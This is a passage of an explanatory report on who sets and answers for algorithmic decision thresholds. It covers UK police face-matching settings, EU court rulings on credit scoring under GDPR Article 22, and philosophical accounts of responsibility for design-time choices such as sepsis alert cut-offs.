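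That is probably too harsh on the police. The laboratory used clear photographs, but security camera images are often blurred or badly lit, so even correct matches can get low scores. A threshold that loses 7% of correct matches among good photographs could lose far more among bad ones. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many leads at the old threshold turned out to be right, which would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

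They also don't report whether anyone considered a compromise. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the hit rate by less than two percentage points and the false-match rate from 2.7% to 0.2%. At 0.85, the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. The NPCC could have tested whether 0.85 lost too many suspects in real searches.

The argument for the lower threshold is that a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified, while a false match does little harm if an officer quickly rules it out. Under those assumptions, the threshold formula gives a low setting. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that incorrect matches also divert police resources.

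User complaints changed this setting, just as nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, but the nurses wanted fewer alerts and the police wanted more matches. A false sepsis alert wastes a nurse's time, while a false face match wastes an officer's time and may also lead to the person in the photograph being questioned or arrested. User complaints are therefore a much better guide to a threshold when its errors mainly harm the users themselves.

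The people in the photographs had no part in either decision, and the data protection regulator that might have spoken up for them didn't know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and called this disappointing. Another Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, said in *Biometrics* (2025) that the department had briefed the regulator before publishing the test. Both accounts can be true, but the briefing came about 14 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Ministers had known since October 2024, the month of the reversal.

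It is also hard to say who within the police is responsible. Each force has a legal duty to consider how its actions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. According to Jones, the Home Office commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting this duty. But a force that decided the threshold was too low could not change it alone, because one chief constable sets it for all forces.

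### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the software, make the decisions. A trained operator looks at every possible match, and an investigating officer then reviews any that the operator confirms. Police must treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead, and find other evidence before acting on it. These rules existed before the test, and the police reissued the guidance afterwards.

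Two checks by trained people should remove many errors, and they make the low threshold much easier to defend. But the laboratory tested only the software and explicitly left out whether officers correct its bias. Checking the results is also difficult because the software searches 19 million photographs for the faces most like the suspect's, so an innocent person it returns will often look like the suspect to an officer too.

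In November 2026, the police inspectorate published evidence on the checks in a report on retrospective searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Users had also uploaded images that were blurred or contained several faces. The Home Office had said that officers always look for other evidence. The inspectors found that some did not, though they didn't find that the safeguards usually fail.

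Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because their photographs were still in the database.

It is hard to say how many people false matches have harmed. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 forces had told the NPCC of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, but POST has since linked retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The earlier lack of reports was not strong evidence that false matches were harmless, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after one. A campaigner quoted by Bot Mutiny said that police don't log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect without learning why.

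### An unpublished number

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary of the test, the software at the police's setting found the right person in over 99% of searches where there was one to find. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The summary omits the false-match rate, which in the laboratory's results was 2.7% at 0.80 and rose steeply at lower thresholds.

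Other parts of government publish their thresholds. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, its operating procedure for live cameras that scan passers-by, requires a threshold above 0.64 because the laboratory had found no bias at that level. It says police forces with live cameras use the same level. Live systems use different algorithms, so 0.64 on one can be stricter than 0.80 on another. But publication lets outsiders compare the chosen setting with the test results. For the national database, they can make that comparison only by inference.

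### Who will set the next threshold

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the laboratory found settings at which the algorithm was highly accurate, with no significant differences between groups. This could remove much of the conflict the police faced in 2024, when reducing bias meant losing leads.

The police still control the setting. The initial recommendation will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but the summary says that "policing" can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain of too few leads, their national body could lower the threshold again.

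The replacement has also been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to begin testing it early in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, which the Home Office published on 4 November 2026, says forces will be able to adopt the new algorithm from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned that the current one was biased.

The same announcement proposes a law on police facial recognition, following a consultation that closed on 12 February 2026. The law would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog to monitor police use. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court order to stop it from using the technology. The government would also write a legal code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

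A testing requirement would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the laboratory had already tested the software and police chiefs knew that a higher threshold reduced the bias. A law would need to specify which settings are acceptable, or who may change them and whom they must tell. The announcement doesn't specify who will set thresholds or whether they will have to publish them. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), issued on 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether each use of the technology was acceptable. The details are due to appear in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has yet to put before Parliament.

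## German credit scores and the ruling that the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision about a person if the company that receives the score relies on it strongly enough. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had said that the companies using its scores make the decisions. The Home Office made a similar argument when it defended its biased face-matching software by saying that police officers make the decisions.

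SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to do things such as repay a loan, and supplies the scores to its business customers. To produce a score, it assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to deal with.

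The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring was an automated decision under EU law.

### What Article 22 requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

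There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

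These duties apply only if there is a decision, and the GDPR doesn't define the term. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ none of them.

### How the court reached its answer

The court examined three conditions, starting with whether a score can be a decision. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" of either kind. The court concluded that "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

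The second condition was that the decision be based solely on automated processing. The court found this condition met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. It looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the lender handled the application.

The third was a significant effect on the person. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Because such a score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit, calculating it is a decision.

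The court also supported this reading by pointing to the purpose of Article 22. If scoring only prepared the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information. Splitting the work between two companies would therefore leave the applicant without an explanation. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22.

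The CJEU ruled that scoring is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in a law firm commentary, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, that the duties for such decisions now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law, since a German statute might have authorised the scoring. It also didn't establish that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have had the loan. The only statute that might have applied was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based only on address data. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that provision, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation.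 The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges, but said that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition.

In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement for Paragraph 31 that would have covered the creation of scores as well as their use and banned address data from them altogether. Parliament had not passed it when the governing coalition collapsed that November. SCHUFA, meanwhile, announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which should be much easier to explain to the people it rates.

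### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice took the phrase "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and did not set a percentage for it. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, said it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score is a decision, and noted that the answer rested on a factual finding about what banks do. A court that heard different evidence about another lender could reach the opposite result.

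Even a refusal rate close to 100% can overstate how strongly a bank draws on a credit score. Suppose 1,000 people with scores below a bank's cut-off apply for loans, and the bank refuses 960 of them. If the bank's own income check would have ruled out 700 of them anyway, the score accounts for only the other 260 refusals. To measure the score's influence, a court would need to know what the bank would have decided without it. The Court of Justice did not have to examine this because it took the German court's finding as given.

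The ruling is harder to apply when people follow a score less often. In Allegheny County, staff declined to investigate 34% of the calls that the screen labelled mandatory. That is too many to say the label determined the outcome in almost all cases, but it still influenced which families the county investigated. The court didn't say whether that much influence would be enough to make the label itself the decision.

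A credit agency calculates the score, but lenders commonly choose their own cut-offs for an "insufficient" score, so the same score can pass at one bank and fail at another. In such cases, calling the score the decision makes the agency responsible for an outcome it only partly controlled. The court's approach makes more sense as a way of allocating duties, because the agency knows how it calculated the score and is the right party to explain that calculation, but only the bank can explain its cut-off.

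### Token reviewers and unknown uses

A lender might try to escape Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every refusal, so that the process is no longer "solely" automated. Guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018 rule out such token reviews by requiring that human involvement be meaningful and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant would struggle to prove that the clerk had confirmed a refusal without properly reviewing it.

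The 2023 ruling makes it less useful to add a clerk who approves every refusal, at least for the credit agency. The clerk doesn't change how SCHUFA produced the score, and low scores still lead to refusal. The bank may still have a reason to add the clerk, because its own refusal can be a separate automated decision.

Suppose, though, that a bank properly reviews everyone below the cut-off and lends to three in ten of them. That is better for applicants, but a low score no longer almost always leads to refusal, so the agency could argue that it isn't making a decision. Those still refused would then risk losing their right to an explanation from the agency, even though the score may have counted against them as much as before.

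The agency may also not know how its customers use its scores. It might supply the same score to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, a phone company that uses it to set a deposit, and a landlord who gives it little weight. Under the court's test, the calculation is a decision in the bank's case and perhaps not in the landlord's. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on choices its customers make after it has calculated the score.

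The judgment doesn't say what an agency should do about this. Ignorance looks like a poor defence, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. An agency could ask its customers how they use the scores, or treat every score as a decision and prepare to explain it. It could also forbid customers by contract from relying heavily on the score, but that would help only if they obeyed.

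### Reliance instead of agency

The Court of Justice considered what happened to people with low scores, not whether SCHUFA acted on the bank's behalf or under its control. SCHUFA's description of itself as a supplier of information made no difference. American courts are using a different method in the Workday case, where the argument begins with the relationship between the companies because the applicants have to show that Workday was the employers' agent.

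The two methods partly overlap. In Chang's account of agency, it also matters whether recruiters almost always follow a vendor's recommendations, but there must be an agency relationship as well. The consequences also differ, since an agent in Workday's position could be liable for discrimination, whereas a company that makes automated decisions under Article 22 must have a legal basis for them and explain them.

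Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* argues that the ruling will matter well beyond banking. The GDPR's preamble supports this, since it gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The court's reasoning would seem to apply if employers rejected nearly everyone a vendor's software graded low.

But the relationship between the companies could matter again, because the duties in Article 22 fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines the purpose and means of the processing. SCHUFA produces scores as its own business and was plainly a controller. A vendor that runs software on an employer's applications, following the employer's instructions, can argue that it is only a "processor". The employer would then owe applicants an explanation of a model it may not understand, which is similar to the gap the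 court wanted to close.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A right to an explanation is worth little if the company can decide how much to say. The court addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated assessment, that she couldn't afford it.

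The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had not done so properly. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna authorities then refused to enforce the judgment on the ground that the agency had said enough, although it had added nothing since. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had given her indicated a very good credit standing, while its actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

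An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It did not think that a complex formula alone or a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, an agency might tell an applicant that one fewer unpaid bill would have raised her score above the threshold.

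That sort of explanation is more useful to most people than a formula, but harder to check. Checking matters because, as in CK's case, the information an applicant gets can suggest the opposite of the real result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, explains that a company can't use business secrecy to withhold the information from a regulator or court, which must then weigh the competing interests. The regulator or court can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation even if the applicant never sees it.

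Whatever a court orders, an explanation of one person's score also can't reveal bias that shows up only across many people's records. A patient who got an accurate explanation of a score from Optum's care-management model still couldn't have seen the model's racial bias.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have reworded Article 22 to make clear that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The conditions look much like the existing exceptions, but the starting point would change from a prohibition to a permission, which could matter in doubtful cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, complained that the proposal made automated decisions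 easier.

The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were not keen on the change to Article 22 either. By March, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise text had dropped it. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a second compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarified the exception for contracts.

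Under a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. A bank could therefore argue that automated refusals are "necessary" for its loan contracts even though it employs loan officers. The applicant would keep the right to ask for a human and contest the result.

It's less clear how much this would help a credit agency, because OQ wanted a contract with a lender, not with SCHUFA. The exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might argue that its scoring is necessary for somebody else's contract, but the court didn't consider that argument in its 2023 judgment.

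Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly. AK Europa says the Commission wanted to let people use their right of access only for data protection purposes. A company might then object that someone like CK made her request because she wanted a phone contract. The Council's May draft is narrower and would require the company to show an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation.

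The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, so Article 22 still applies as the court interpreted it in 2023.

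## Who is morally responsible for a choice made at design time

The European court gave SCHUFA a duty to explain its scores without deciding whether anyone had behaved badly. A company can owe someone an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame for what happened, or at least has to answer for it. A person can deserve blame even when what they did was legal.

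Suppose a hospital runs a vendor's sepsis model and keeps the recommended alert cut-off of 6. One night a patient's score rises to 5 and stays there, so no alert appears. The nurse has eleven other patients, and the patient dies of sepsis that staff would probably have caught in time with an alert. A data scientist at the vendor chose the model's label, a product manager chose the recommended cut-off, a hospital committee accepted it, and the nurse was on the ward.

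Philosophers usually say that people are responsible for something only if they had enough control and enough knowledge. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes these conditions as the freedom and control needed to make a choice, and reasonable access to the information needed to judge it. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, which is why people don't blame tools.

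Fixing a decision at design time separates control over it from knowledge of the person it affects. The people who chose the cut-off controlled the rule but had never heard of this patient. The nurse could have known a good deal about him, but she had no control over the rule and received no alert to check on him, so both she and they seem to have a partial excuse.

The excuse is weaker for the people who chose the cut-off. If they knew that the model's sensitivity was 60% at that setting, they knew that about 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis would get no alert, even though they couldn't know which 40. A water company that skips its safety tests doesn't know who will fall ill either, and few people would accept that as a defence.

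The people who chose the alarm's cut-off have to answer for it, but they deserve blame only if they chose badly, for example by never checking how many patients each setting would miss. Almost any cut-off that spares nurses some false alarms will miss somebody, so the death of one patient who scored below it doesn't show that it was a bad choice.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described a version of this problem in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame the official at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and could have avoided.

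The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and identified four barriers to accountability. Many people work on a system, developers treat bugs as a natural hazard, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her argument. Machine learning involves more people, for example when developers build on a model that another company trained for general use. Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm back through all these contributors is difficult but possible.

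They also describe a new form of the excuse about bugs. If a skin-cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developers can say that any wrong diagnosis was among the 6% they expected. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the 6% divides between missed cancers and false alarms, which somebody influenced by setting the cut-off.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that people in organisations tend to give. If the vendor's product manager is excused because anyone else in the job would also have recommended 6, then every possible replacement is excused too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. People who say they had no choice usually mean that they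 didn't choose their options. The hospital committee didn't decide which trade-offs the model offered, but it picked one of them.

Thompson also recommends specifying what someone is responsible for. It may be impossible to say who caused the man's death, but fairly easy to say who left the cut-off at 6 without testing it on the hospital's own patients.

Thompson accepts that this approach is limited, because even after everyone has taken the blame for their own part, those parts can look very small beside the harm. Thompson therefore wants organisations to give particular people the job of monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its faults, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if this isn't done. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know a system best are often friends with the people who run it. For a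 cut-off, though, the remedy could be as simple as requiring one named person to review the number every year.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the stronger claim that sometimes nobody is responsible. Normally, a manufacturer gives the operator a manual describing what the machine will do, and control and responsibility pass to the operator. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This arrangement breaks down when machines keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else controlled the system either.

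Unlike the lift, the first Epic sepsis model had fixed weights, and identifiable people chose its label and recommended thresholds. These people had control over what they chose, whether or not anyone had control over the lift.

Matthias also argues that designers of neural networks lose some control because they can test how a network behaves but can't read what it has learned. This holds even if the network stops learning before it is used. But designers can still measure how often the network errs at each cut-off. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistic because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. This is a reasonable point about a single error, but a threshold setter controls the rate of errors, which the statistic describes.

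One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm, provided everyone knew the program's limitations beforehand. But he writes in a footnote that the programmer "(correctly) decided" to shift the errors in that direction. If programmers can make this decision correctly, they can also make it wrongly. The programmer escapes blame here because the choice was a good one, not because nobody could be blamed for it.

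### The person nearest the accident

Blame can also fall wrongly on someone who had little control over the system that failed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the system's operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

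The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish complains that news coverage concentrated on the operators and largely left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

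The nurse in the sepsis example could easily end up in the same position, because an inquiry into the death would find her name on the chart and not the product manager's. Companies sometimes encourage this. When researchers found racial bias in Optum's care-management model, its parent company stressed the importance of doctors' expertise.

Even so, public criticism of that model fell mostly on the company, as it did with Epic's. Elish's examples are dramatic accidents with somebody at the controls, but people usually discover a biased label as a pattern in thousands of records, which doesn't point to any particular nurse or doctor. Frontline staff are probably at more risk of unfair blame after a single death than after a statistical study.

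### When an organisation does what none of its members wanted

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but no court held any individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. In a theory he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List argues that some organisations can be responsible in their own right, in addition to any responsibility their members have.

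List gives a reason to think this is more than a convenient fiction. In one example, three judges ruling on a contract reach a decision that each of them rejects. The same can happen in a hospital committee. Suppose the committee should adopt a model only if it is accurate enough, the cut-off suits the hospital's patients, and staff have time to respond to alerts.

| | Accurate enough? | Suitable cut-off? | Enough staff time? | Adopt the model? |
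|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each question separately and follows the results, the hospital adopts the model even though all three members think it shouldn't. The hospital has then made a choice, through its own procedure, that none of its members made. Individuals, including whoever designed the procedure, can still be responsible for their parts in that choice, but List sees no reason why their shares of responsibility should add up to the hospital's.

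List admits that wanting someone to blame doesn't prove that a responsible group exists. If pedestrians happen to crowd together and cause a stampede, there may be nobody to hold responsible. An organisation can be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements, get the relevant information and act on both. A hospital with a committee that debates cut-offs easily meets these conditions, but one that turned on the default cut-off and never discussed it might not, so neglect could become an excuse. List answers that society could refuse to let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings until they show that they have procedures for meeting the conditions. By that standard, a hospital with no means of judging a model shouldn't be using one.

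Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this treats all its members alike. An analyst who warned that the cut-off was too high would be treated the same as the manager who ignored the warning. He is less interested in whether organisations are moral agents, since the law can fine them either way.

### Accepting an error rate

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

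Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, such as deciding whether a borderline tissue sample counts as diseased. Their arguments apply to most of what a model's designers do. Choosing a cut-off resembles deciding when the evidence is strong enough, and choosing a label resembles classifying the borderline samples. Anyone who accepts a cut-off accepts its error rates, and so makes a value judgement, even if they never think about it.

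The main objection comes from people who want science to be free of such values. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let the people who use the results decide what to do. On this view, a vendor should supply the probability that a patient has sepsis and let the hospital choose the cut-off. This is attractive because the vendor doesn't know how many nurses are on the ward and has no special insight into how bad a needless blood test is.

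Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and the evidence for that hypothesis could also be too weak. A scientist who gives a range instead still has to accept that the probability lies within it.

A vendor whose predictive model reports only a probability has still chosen which outcome to predict. Epic's first label was a billing code, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have given the probability of a billing code. Somebody also has to turn the probability into an alert, because a nurse with twelve patients can't assess a new probability for each of them every 15 minutes. Jeffrey's proposal moves part of the value judgement from the vendor to the hospital, which is often a good idea, but it doesn't remove the need for that judgement.

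Someone can also make this judgement well without being entitled to make it. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power over other people needs fair procedures and proper authority, even when it is used for good ends. He discusses Northpointe, whose COMPAS software predicts reoffending and informs decisions about pretrial detention. Influencing bail decisions across several American jurisdictions used to require going through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could now do it by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use, although no voter or legislature gave the chief executive that authority.

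Lazar also thinks that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. British police make this difficult by not publishing their face-matching threshold.

Who is entitled to choose probably depends on who bears the errors. On a hospital ward, patients mainly bear the harm from both missed cases and needless tests, so the hospital has good reason to ask them what they would prefer. One patient can't make the choice alone, because her false alarms take up time that nurses need for other patients. An employer has a fair claim to decide how many people it can afford to interview, but a vendor like Workday has a much weaker claim to decide what counts as a good match at thousands of employers. Police chiefs are poorly suited to choose a face-matching threshold on everyone's behalf, because other people bear the harm from false matches.

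### Four answers

All of this leaves at least four answers to who is responsible for the man whose score stopped at 5.

The designer is one candidate for responsibility. The vendor's staff chose the label and the recommended cut-off, and they knew more than anyone else about how the model errs. Their choices also reach every customer, so one careless decision can do the same damage in hundreds of hospitals. But they didn't know this ward or its patients. If they published the error rates and told customers to test the model locally, it's hard to see what more they could have done about a hospital that ignored them. Holding "the designer" responsible also again raises the problem of many hands, since the data scientist who wrote the code may have had no say in the recommended cut-off.

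Another answer is that the hospital is responsible. It could have refused the model or changed the cut-off, and only it could test the cut-off on its own patients. It also owed those patients a duty of care, which buying software doesn't remove. This argument is convincing for a large teaching hospital, but less so for a small independent one with no analysts, which had no good way of knowing whether refusing the model would lead to more deaths or fewer.

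The nurse is the third candidate, because she had the last chance to prevent the death and was the only one who could see the patient. There is some evidence that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less likely to follow a machine's bad advice (Skitka and colleagues, cited in Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, *Computer Says No*, 2021).

But Adensamer and colleagues also give the best argument against blaming the nurse. When an organisation introduces this kind of software, power often moves from its employees to outside developers who know less about the daily work, but the employees remain answerable for the results. They object that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". An employee who can't examine or change a discriminatory model can't be accountable for its discrimination. By the same principle, the nurse isn't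 responsible for an alert that never appeared. She would still be responsible for ignoring a patient who was obviously feverish and confused, because she could notice that without an alert.

The fourth answer is that everyone is responsible in proportion to their control. This seems the most plausible, since it explains what is right about the others, but it is less precise than it sounds. Control has no unit of measurement, and the shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If the product manager hid the number of missed cases and the committee never asked for it, each could be fully to blame.

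A more serious worry is that organisations could reduce their responsibility by giving up control. A hospital might buy a model it can't adjust, or avoid collecting the data that would show how many patients the model misses. Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests that the hospital still controlled the choice not to know, or not to be able to change the model. Its share of responsibility should therefore depend on the control it could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it had on the night the man died.

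Adensamer and colleagues worry that when so many parties are involved, there may be a "responsibility vacuum", where nobody is responsible in practice. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they built a questionnaire tool called VERA to find these vacuums in advance. An organisation enters who does each task, who bears the consequences if it goes wrong, and who has the authority to stop or change the system. VERA then flags tasks assigned to nobody and people who are responsible for something they can't change. A hospital using it might find that nobody had been assigned to check the cut-off. The pandemic stopped the researchers from testing VERA in real organisations, so it isn't clear how much it helps.

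### Whom people actually blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 US residents read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The rejection came with no explanation, or with the explanation that she lacked experience or that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

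An ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed anyone. This is some evidence against the common argument that explainable AI makes it easier to hold people responsible. The sexist explanation made participants blame the developer and the company more, but not the AI.

The second experiment, with 406 people, was set in an emergency room. Taylor arrived with nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the hospital's AI classed her as non-critical. The explanations varied as before, and the ordinary one was that she had no existing conditions. After waiting eight hours, she either saw a doctor and got medication, or had a heart attack and died. The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor explained, after setting aside the effect of the other.

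| | Developer | Hospital | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Whether Taylor died | 2% | 7% | 2% |

Participants seem to have judged the developer mainly by whether the system was unfair, and the hospital mainly by whether someone was hurt. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants judged each by what it controls, which is close to the proportional answer. Developers decide how the system works, and hospitals decide whether to use it.

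But the hospital did the same thing whether Taylor lived or died. Philosophers call this moral luck: people get more or less blame for the same conduct because of how things happened to turn out. If the public reacts this way, a hospital with a reckless cut-off and a lucky year will attract less criticism than a careful hospital with one well-publicised death.

The experiments also made unfairness much easier to see than it usually is. When a real model rejects someone for being a woman, its output doesn't include that reason. People would probably blame developers less if they had to work out the unfairness for themselves.

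The experiments also do not test Elish's theory, because the "user" was a company or a hospital, the AI made the decision alone, and the stories contained no recruiter or nurse who could have overruled it. Adding a nurse to the emergency-room story, with and without time to check on Taylor, would show whether people blame her less when she had no time.

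## How laws divide duties between vendors and users

People usually argue about blame after someone has been hurt, as the participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments did, but legislators can assign duties beforehand. They can decide who must test a model, who must train the staff and who pays if the model injures somebody. The European Union has gone furthest, in its AI Act and its new Product Liability Directive. In early December 2026, though, neither would help an injured patient much, because the AI Act's main duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and the directive takes effect on 9 December and mostly covers newer products. American rules are fragmented, and many of them bind the hospital or employer that uses a model rather than the company that built it.

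### Who does what under the AI Act

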